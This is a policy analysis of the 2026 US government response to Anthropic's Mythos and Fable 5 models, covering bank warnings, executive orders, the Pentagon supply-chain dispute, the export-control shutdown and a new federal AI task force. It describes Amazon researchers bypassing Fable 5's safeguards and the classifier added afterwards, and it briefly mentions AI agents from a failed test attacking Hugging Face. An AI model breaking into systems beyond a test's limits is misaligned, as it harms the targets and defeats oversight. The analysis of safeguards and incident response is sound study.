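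There is little evidence of pressure from banks. Bessent and Powell summoned the bankers. Banks also had a reason not to draw attention to the danger, since regulators already make them hold capital against cyberattacks, which they have sometimes resented. Banks may have lobbied privately without leaving a trace, but Bessent did not need lobbying to worry about the financial system. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) cites unnamed officials who said he thought the response was too slow to protect the financial system. His influence may also explain why the order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws, a job Frazier and Rozenshtein would have expected to go to CISA or NIST.

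Sacks left his White House post in March, shortly before the policy began to change. His absence from the daily drafting may have made it easier for officials to propose a review, but it cannot explain why they became alarmed. He might not have resisted their first steps, since in April he said on his podcast that Anthropic's warning about cyberattacks was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). He had also kept his access to the president and a position as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. His call in May helped delay the signing by 12 days.

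Of the possible explanations for the order, public opinion fits the evidence worst. Platformer described a growing backlash against AI, but much of it concerned data centres, which the order does not address. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and more than 60 other conservatives asked the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Trump instead signed an order that made testing voluntary, without an audience. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that falling poll numbers might yet push him towards a tougher line. Those numbers could help explain why he returned to the order so soon, but nobody has published direct evidence that they did.

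The most plausible account combines three of the explanations: private warnings alarmed Vance and Bessent, the announcement made Mythos urgent for the rest of the government, and Sacks's departure removed an obstacle to drafting an order. Too much happened within ten weeks to measure how much each contributed. The dates of the White House briefing and Vance's call would help most in judging this. If both came after 7 April, the bank meeting would be almost the only evidence that private warnings mattered.

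### Objections at the time

#### The threat was manageable

Sacks accepted that Mythos was dangerous but did not think it called for a new government role. In May he complained that people were treating it "like some existential threat". He thought it wasn't "as long as everyone does what they're supposed to do", by which he meant using AI to strengthen digital security. He also predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so restricting American companies would not remove the danger.

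Vance had already identified the weak point in this argument, which is that a small hospital or water plant may have nobody to do the work the argument requires. Finding flaws is also easier than repairing them. Anthropic later described checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck, even for organisations that had the model.

Most of the order followed Sacks's advice anyway, because it told agencies to improve their defences and help others with theirs. His remaining objection was that a voluntary review could become compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein agreed that it could, but thought having no agreed process would be worse. They argued that the government would still get early access to models, but through private deals with varying terms, and that after a serious attack, officials under pressure would improvise something harsher.

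#### AI models are not medicines

Hassett's comparison drew the sharpest criticism. Neil Chilson said in the Wall Street Journal that copying the FDA would overturn Trump's pro-growth approach to AI. Chilson leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that opposes heavy government intervention.

Neither version of the order resembled drug approval. Görgen points out that Congress created the FDA, that the agency works under public rules, and that companies can challenge its decisions in court. The FDA can also keep a medicine off the market, whereas officials cannot block a model under the order, and much of the testing is secret. Chilson was right to oppose what Hassett described, but Hassett's description of the order was inaccurate.

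Chilson had a better point about delay, which did apply to the draft: companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, reviewing every model for 90 days would have meant testing an average of six at once, compared with two under a 30-day limit. These are upper estimates, because not every model would cross the threshold, but Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubted that the testing centre had the staff for a 90-day queue.

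The law firm Jones Walker drew a harsher conclusion from the cut. It reasoned that removing two-thirds of the window would have been a serious loss if the longer window had really improved safety, and inferred that the administration saw the window as harmful to competitiveness rather than as a safeguard. Limited testing capacity would be a more innocent explanation, but Trump's public remarks were about China, not a shortage of testers.

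#### The developer set the agenda

Anthropic built the model, judged how dangerous it was, briefed the government and chose who could use it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab said the most striking thing was "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors". A US official told Axios that Anthropic was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". Anthropic did gain from the alarm, which got its chief executive into the White House while the Pentagon was trying to exclude the company from military work.

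Anthropic had an interest in this claim, but outsiders could check parts of it. The makers of OpenBSD and other affected software had repaired the flaws that Anthropic described. For many unrepaired flaws, the company published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text. When it later releases the details, anyone can use the hashes to confirm that it has not altered them. UK AISI also tested Mythos and found that it outperformed earlier models. Even Sacks, who accused Anthropic of habitually scaring people, found the danger plausible because models that write better code should also be better at finding flaws in it.

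The objection is stronger for the first days than for the rest of the period. When Bessent and Powell met the bankers, no government had published a test of Mythos. Anthropic had offered to help American officials evaluate it, but Platformer could not establish whether they had accepted. By the time Trump signed the order, officials had AISI's results, and agencies had several weeks of experience with the model. The government was right to warn the banks before it could check everything, because a warning could do little harm. Asking a company to limit its customers required better evidence, some of which was available by late April.

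### A proposal for private warnings

The executives left the bank meeting with a serious warning but no public guidance on how to respond. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a post by Cornell Law School master's student Ovais Rehman Shah on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, argues that this informality creates three legal risks for the banks. Delaware courts expect directors to respond to clear warnings about their company's main risks. Securities rules require public companies to disclose important cyber risks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose security was unreasonable given what it knew. If hackers later broke into one of the banks, its lawyers would have to argue over what was said at the meeting, which each person there might remember differently.

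Shah wants the Treasury, the bank regulators and CISA to issue joint guidance with four parts:

1. The conditions for calling a meeting. These include a credible assessment that a model is much better than earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws, evidence that it has done so in software the institutions use, and a finding that ordinary channels are inadequate.
2. The institutions that must send their most senior executive, including the largest banks and major energy and healthcare organisations.
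3. A confidential written summary for everyone who attended, by a set deadline.
4. A duty on each institution to give the summary to its board's risk committee, record its response and update its risk assessment.

Regulators may prefer to leave no record, because a court could order them to produce it and companies could treat it as a precedent. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers will write their own versions anyway, and the regulators will have no chance to correct them. The rules on bank examinations would also let regulators keep the summary confidential.

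The written summary is the most useful part of the proposal. It would have helped JPMorgan, whose chief executive was absent, and would take the Treasury perhaps a day's work. Neither agency has published a written record of the meeting, but officials may have kept notes, so Shah overstates when he writes that the meeting produced none.

The guidance also leaves open who must make the "credible" assessment. If a developer's own tests are enough, Anthropic's announcement would have largely justified the April meeting, and a less careful company could do the same with a weaker claim. Regulators could require a second opinion from a government tester, or state in the summary that they do not have one yet.

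Small banks would get little from the current proposal. It requires only banks whose failure would threaten the whole financial system to attend, while Vance was worried about banks in small towns. Regulators could send small banks a shorter version of the summary, without the confidential details, on the same day.

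## Choosing what to do after a warning

A warning like the one Bessent and Powell gave the banks does little harm if it is mistaken, but stronger measures can do a lot. The Trump administration used or threatened several such measures against Anthropic in 2026. Officials faced the hardest decision in June, when they took about a day to respond to a reported flaw in a model already on sale.

### The range of measures

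The table lists the measures from lightest to heaviest. An executive can take the first six itself but can only propose the last.

| Measure | Legal basis | Speed | Reach | How to undo it | A real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private persuasion | None needed | Hours | Whoever agrees | Stop asking | White House opposition to wider access to Mythos, April 2026 |
| Voluntary agreement | An agency's ordinary powers | Days to months | Those who sign | Either side leaves | Commerce's testing agreements with five developers |
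| Hardening government systems | The president's authority over agencies; federal information security law | Orders in days, repairs over months | Government networks | Amend the order | The 30-day deadlines in Executive Order 14409 |
| Procurement terms or exclusion | Contract law; two supply chain statutes | Days to order, months to carry out | Agencies and their contractors | Withdraw the order, or lose in court | The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic |
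| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | The same day | Up to every foreign user | Send another letter | Fable 5 |
| Emergency powers | Defense Production Act; International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Days to weeks | The companies or dealings that an order names | The president revokes the order | Biden's reporting rules for AI developers |
| New law | A vote of Congress and the president's signature | Months to years | Everyone the law covers | Usually another law | Computer Security Act of 1987 |

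Heavier measures can be faster than lighter ones. A cabinet secretary can impose an export control with one letter, while repairing the government's own computers takes months. That speed makes export controls tempting in an emergency.

Hardening government systems is the safest measure to start before anyone has verified a warning, because their flaws need repair whether or not the warning is true. The repairs also protect against models from other companies and countries. The work requires staff, so Executive Order 14409 also told the federal personnel office to widen its hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, according to the Congressional Research Service.

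Persuasion and voluntary agreements leave a company free to refuse, at least formally. On 26 June 2026 a developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step". *Fable's Return and Fallout* identifies the developer as OpenAI and describes the preview as "government-mandated". Both descriptions are understandable, because the Commerce Department had shown two weeks earlier that it could act against a company that declined a request.

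Emergency powers have gaps as a basis for restricting a model, though they may look stronger than other options. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the emergency economic powers law protects "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. Another emergency order, on foreign threats to information technology, was designed for imports.

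A statute takes a long time to pass, but it can give every developer the same rules. Representative Gregory Meeks complained in July that major policy increasingly arrived in private letters to individual companies, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The supply chain risk dispute

The Pentagon used procurement against Anthropic in a way that affected much more than its own purchases. Procurement seems like a mild tool because a government can decline to buy a product for almost any reason.

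The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security by labeling the company a supply chain risk, or might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

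At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the 5 p.m. deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. He issued the formal determination on 3 March, and its entire reasoning was in a four-page memorandum.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results.

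| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have bad intent? | Yes | No |
| The government's motive | Retaliation for Anthropic's criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Failure to give notice first | A serious error | A harmless error |
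| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two rulings are compatible on what the statutes require. The appeals court accepted that the first statute might require the supplier to be hostile and found that the second did not. One judge dissented on that point. The second ruling mattered more to contractors because the government needed only one valid designation to make them remove Claude from Pentagon work.

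The Pentagon's worry was serious, because an officer who relies on a model in combat needs to know that it will not refuse a lawful order partway through. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, argued that a supplier creates this uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The appeals court found the concern reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at another agency. That example is weak, because the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem.

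The worry justified buying a different model for combat, but it was a much weaker reason for cutting contractors off from Anthropic in unrelated work. The Pentagon had a less drastic option, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

In a brief reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials also objected that the Pentagon had announced its decision and found its reasons afterwards. They wrote that a proper determination identifies a specific threat, assesses the consequences, considers alternatives and records the reasoning before anyone acts.

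Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

### Fable 5, from release to return

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

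On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that his researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained restricted information about cyberattacks. Axios reported that Bessent was the point of contact. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Jassy may have been responding to that request.

Nolan (2026) reports conflicting accounts of the next day in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*. Sacks said that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Senior officials described the export controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. A person familiar with the company said that it had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. The 90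 minutes could refer to a final ultimatum, but the hours of requests are harder to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic had heard nothing earlier about such a threat.

Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

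Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend. After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. He wrote that the company's engagement had "yielded significant progress" and that Commerce had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands. The letter allowed listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios reports in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access.

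Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. When it blocks a request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

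#### Commerce's legal authority

Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or access to one over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown notes that three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, suggest that access to cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

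The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreigner, including civilians in Britain. Commerce could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument because export rules do not count a merely possible transfer as a release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the authority plausible but the facts unclear. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

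### Possible harm against a narrow flaw

The government had good reasons to hurry. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. A way around safeguards can spread online within hours, and nobody can take back an attack program once the model has written it. On Friday afternoon, officials could not be sure that the method would yield only minor results.

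Amazon was also a credible source because, although it competed with Anthropic, it was an investor in the company and had something to lose by raising the alarm. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the same method. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it. An unnamed official defended singling out Anthropic by saying that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level.

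Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other models had the same abilities. It gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic was right, a foreign attacker who lost access to Fable 5 that evening could have continued with another model.

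Anthropic also argued that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once, and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that a rule of recalling models over narrower jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

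Anthropic ran the comparison itself, on a report that the public has not seen, while it was preparing to sell shares. But others have partly supported the company. Anthropic says that Commerce's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a researcher who reviewed the findings thought the government had "scored an own goal". On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this report. But officials had to worry about what a skilled attacker could have achieved with the same method and another month of effort, and Anthropic's tests do not show that.

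### The decision as a procedure

Even a correct decision can come from a bad procedure, and officials will use the procedure again with different facts.

The first weakness is that nobody outside government can tell who checked Amazon's claim. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's testing centre but did not describe a test of Amazon's finding. The centre probably knew the model already, since Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. But only about a day passed between Jassy's warning and the letter. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said that it did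 not need their review.

By Friday night Anthropic had already reported that other public models could find the same flaws. Government testers could probably have run the same comparison in those few hours, and Lutnick would then have known whether a shutdown would deprive attackers of anything.

A developer needs to know what a flaw is to fix it quickly, but the government gave Anthropic too little information. The letter did not explain the specific concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic found a report that it believed was the basis for the order and responded to that.

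Anthropic also had only hours to choose between a repair and a withdrawal, even by the officials' account. The repair took up to 18 days, though neither side has said how much of that time went to engineering and how much to negotiation.

Commerce's order was poorly suited to the problem. Amazon had found a weakness in a safeguard, but the order restricted access by nationality. Taken literally, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a British hospital. It stopped the criminal only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had gone only to known partners who did not need to bypass Fable's safeguards.

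There were smaller remedies than cutting off every foreign user. Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to an older model for the weekend. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so it could also have searched for anyone who had already used the method. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused any repair, officials had reason to order one, but they could have ordered one of these smaller remedies.

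Nobody seems to have published a total cost for the shutdown. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks after three days on sale. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, companies had to find every tool that used either of the two models and work out which of their users were foreign. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argued that the shutdown hurt the people who defend networks. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that foreign buyers may now look for other suppliers, even if the alternatives are worse. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cautions against reading the order as a deliberate move against Europe, but the motive made no difference to a hospital that lost the model.

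A ban could also hinder the next warning. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress feared that developers would tell the government less about their models if candour could lead to a ban. So far Anthropic has done the opposite. It promised earlier access for government testers, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order. This may increase participation in the 30-day review, but it also makes the review less voluntary than the order says.

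Officials were right to ask for a repair first, and a refusal would have justified going further. Their mistake was to go from phone calls to a worldwide licence requirement without giving written evidence, an end date or conditions for lifting it. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked for most of this on 18 June. In their letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), they asked 12 questions, including who had tested the model, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence, and who would decide when to restore access.

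### A checklist for an unverified warning

Both disputes suggest a routine that an office can prepare in advance:

1. Write down exactly what the model did, who reported it and what they stand to gain.
2. Ask a government tester to repeat the result and try the same tasks on older and rival models.
3. Send the developer the evidence in writing, without any secret parts, and name an official who can answer questions.
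4. Warn the people who defend exposed systems, and begin repairs that are worth making anyway.
5. Ask for the smallest step that would stop the harm and that the developer can undo, with a deadline in hours or days.
6. If the developer refuses or the step fails, order the lightest measure that would work, and put the legal basis in writing.
7. Give the order an end date, and state what would lift it sooner.

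Officials can ask for a limited restriction while the tests are still running. In the Fable case, testers could have repeated Amazon's result on Thursday night, and Anthropic could have restricted cybersecurity requests on Friday. Lutnick could have kept a broader order ready for Monday.

A shared scale would help officials judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little work it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The companies should not be the only ones scoring jailbreaks, because each has an interest in low scores for its own model and perhaps high scores for its rivals' models.

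The case for starting small depends on how much of the harm the small step prevents. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is right, *H* the daily harm if it is and nobody acts, and *s* the share of that harm that the small step prevents. If the large step prevents all of it, the large step is better when

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *H* > the extra daily cost of the large step.

Suppose a real flaw would cause $1 billion of harm a day, a shutdown costs $10 million a day, and a partial block costs $1 million. If the block prevents 80 percent of the harm, a shutdown is worth its extra cost only when the warning has at least a 4.5 percent chance of being right. If the block prevents just 20 percent, that threshold falls to about 1.1 percent. These amounts are invented, and real officials will rarely know them. But because the threshold depends on how much harm the block prevents, officials should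 spend their first hours finding out whether the block works.

The rule of starting small fails in a few situations, the most important being when the harm can't be reversed. If a developer is about to publish a model for anyone to download, or a thief is copying one, a mild first step may not prevent it, and a stronger second step would then be too late. Fable 5 was different because it ran on computers from which Anthropic or its partners could withdraw it at any time.

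Starting small also fails when attackers are already using the ability against hospitals or power companies and more people die each day that officials spend escalating gradually. It can fail when the first request alerts someone who would hide evidence, such as a dishonest employee. An official in a hurry will usually believe that one of these exceptions applies, so whoever signs a drastic order should have to write down which one and the evidence for it.

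## Deciding which agency leads and which risks count

When Amazon reported a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department responded with export controls, the quickest power it had. If the Treasury or CISA had been in charge, Anthropic would probably have received a different demand. A president who picks a lead agency therefore also decides part of the policy, often before anyone has debated it.

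### What each agency brings

An agency's powers limit what it can order, its contacts affect whom it warns first, and its secrecy rules determine who else can learn the reasons for those orders and warnings. Each agency also treats harm as the kind of damage its staff have spent their careers trying to prevent.

| Possible lead | Powers | Closest contacts | Secrecy | Harm that its staff look for first |
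|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Sanctions; influence over bank supervisors | Heads of banks, foreign finance ministries | Mostly confidential business information, which it can discuss with the banks concerned | A loss of confidence in the financial system |
| Commerce | Export licences; testing agreements with developers | AI developers, chip makers, exporters | Mostly trade secrets and licence applications | A rival country getting American technology, or American companies losing customers |
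| National Cyber Director | Advice to the president; review of agencies' cyber budgets | Agencies' security chiefs, infrastructure companies | A mixture of open and classified work | Break-ins to government and essential networks |
| NSA | Rules for national security systems; designation of covered frontier models | The armed forces, cleared contractors, allied spy agencies | Classified by default | A foreign state reading American secrets |
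| Director of National Intelligence | Priorities and budgets of the intelligence agencies | The president, heads of intelligence agencies | Classified, with a legal duty to protect sources | A foreign adversary surprising or overtaking the United States |

If testers found that a model could break into payment software shared by hundreds of small banks, Treasury officials could call bankers that evening. Commerce officials would want to know which foreigners can use the model. The National Cyber Director would call a meeting and press the software's maker to fix the flaw, but he would need another agency's authority if the company refused. The NSA would help with the fix, though its hackers might also see a way into foreign banks that use the same software. Intelligence analysts would try to find out whether a foreign spy agency already had such a model.

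These responses are all reasonable, but none of the five agencies would start with a customer whom a bank's model had unfairly refused a loan, because dealing with that kind of harm is not their job.

### Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had the obvious claim to lead when Mythos appeared, because his office exists to coordinate cyber policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon challenged him, and Cai and colleagues reported that the two disagreed about who was responsible for what. Axios reported that the quarrel had deepened by mid-June. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together. Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials, who may have been taking sides.

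Bessent did better in Executive Order 14409. The text on the White House's website lists the Treasury first among the departments responsible for the testing arrangements, and Cairncross among the people they consult. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, did not usually deal with AI policy, but she also took Bessent's worries about banks seriously. However, his department's clearinghouse for software flaws was due by 2 July, and the White House did not announce its launch until the middle of the month, as Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) shows.

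Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then overtook both of them for a while. Sources told Axios that he had been out of favour for straying from the official line on television and not having a firm grasp of what his department covered. The Fable letter restored him to favour within days, and he was soon leading talks about access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit. One senior official said he was now "fixing a problem" rather than being one.

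Lutnick rose because he had and used a power that took effect the same afternoon; expertise had little to do with it. Cairncross could only coordinate, and his office was about to lose its head of policy. Commerce's testing centre and Cairncross were each holding technical meetings in Washington, so outsiders could not easily tell which office spoke for the government.

### The Super Intelligence Force

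On 4 October Trump gave the leading role to four other officials. His social media announcement is the closest thing to a published founding text, and RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) reprints it in full. Trump told the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to manage the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The post does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "security".

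Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. His vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Bessent is a member. Press accounts of the membership do not mention Lutnick, though none is presented as complete.

The White House has not explained why it passed over the three officials who had competed for the lead. It may have wanted someone who was not involved in their dispute. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* also cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

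#### The charter

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted a charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. Reporters had already obtained the charter, and N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian article based on POLITICO's copy, gives the fullest account of it. The group must recommend ways to prepare government and industry for AI threats in sectors including finance, energy, farming and the emergency services. The charter singles out biosecurity and the water supply. The group's report must also cover standards for advanced models, the consequences of overregulation and possible threats to civil liberties.

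According to Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*, the plans for responding to threats must also prevent "overregulation and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The charter makes developers ultimately responsible for the risks of their models. The government's role is to understand the changes and enforce existing law.

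The first meeting divided up the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists the assignments:

- Michael leads a committee on how developers report incidents and how the government responds.
- Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility.
- Clayton and Cairncross oversee the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September.
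- David Sacks leads a study of the risks, which the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will carry out.

This arrangement makes up for some of Clayton's weaknesses as a lead. An intelligence director cannot order a company to do anything, but the FTC can sue one for deceiving or unfairly harming consumers. The Pentagon is a large customer, and the personnel office can recruit specialists. Clayton is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission with no background in technology. He has cited the commission's and the Federal Reserve's approaches to managing risk as possible models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

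The choice of Sacks is harder to defend. He had complained in May that people were exaggerating the danger of Mythos, and his call to Trump had helped delay the June order. He may still produce a fair study, but the group would have avoided doubts about its fairness by choosing someone who had not taken a public position.

Accounts differ on how firm the group will be with companies. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that industry would remain the main vehicle for managing risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Kupor sounded tougher in an interview quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, promising that officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies" to report that they had done their work. The charter reportedly raises the question of whether developers should have a legal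 duty to report breaches, but the group discussed no new laws at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

Without new laws, the group depends on statutes Congress wrote for other purposes. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that legal experts question how well product liability and anti-hacking laws fit AI models. For instance, a prosecutor in a hacking case usually has to prove intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count if an AI agent broke into a company on its own during a test.

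MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the role carried or whether it would include reviewing models. The charter lets the group study and recommend, but the published accounts do not mention any power to overrule the NSA on a covered model or Commerce on an export licence. If Bessent and Lutnick disagreed again, Clayton could take the dispute to Wiles but probably could not settle it himself.

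The group's term is 120 days. If the term is counted from the first meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027. Wiles can extend the term or hand the group's work to another agency.

#### The Justice Department's version

Departments are already interpreting the president's goal in their own terms. A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October set up a separate task force, which the department announced on 5 November. The task force is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it coordinates investigations and prosecutions, and targets misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud or otherwise break the law.

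This is a prosecutor's view, and it leaves out harm without an offender. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from a test that went wrong. Michael's committee on incident reports is better placed to handle such cases.

### How security arguments lead to both restraint and speed

Describing AI as a security matter can make governments more cautious, as people who do so often expect, because officials do not want dangerous tools to reach enemies. It can also make governments hurry, because officials want the same tools for their own side. At his confirmation hearing, Clayton described AI as both an opportunity and a threat, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

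Two documents that Trump signed in the first week of June show both effects. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave the government a chance to examine dangerous models before their release. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June, told security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described the memorandum as an attempt to speed up adoption while protecting the models from foreign theft.

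The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adaptation means adjusting commercial or open models for security work. Assurance means the systems should be reliable and controllable. Accountability means that agencies may not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and that commanders remain responsible.

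| Task in Memorandum 11 | Due | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change buying rules so that agencies get the newest models quickly from several suppliers | 3 October | Speed |
| Plan secure computing centres and a range for testing AI | 3 September | Speed, with better testing |
| Write standard testing methods for national security uses | 3 October | Restraint |
| Help willing developers to protect their models from theft | 3 October | Restraint on who gets the models |
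| Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September | Depends on the new wording |

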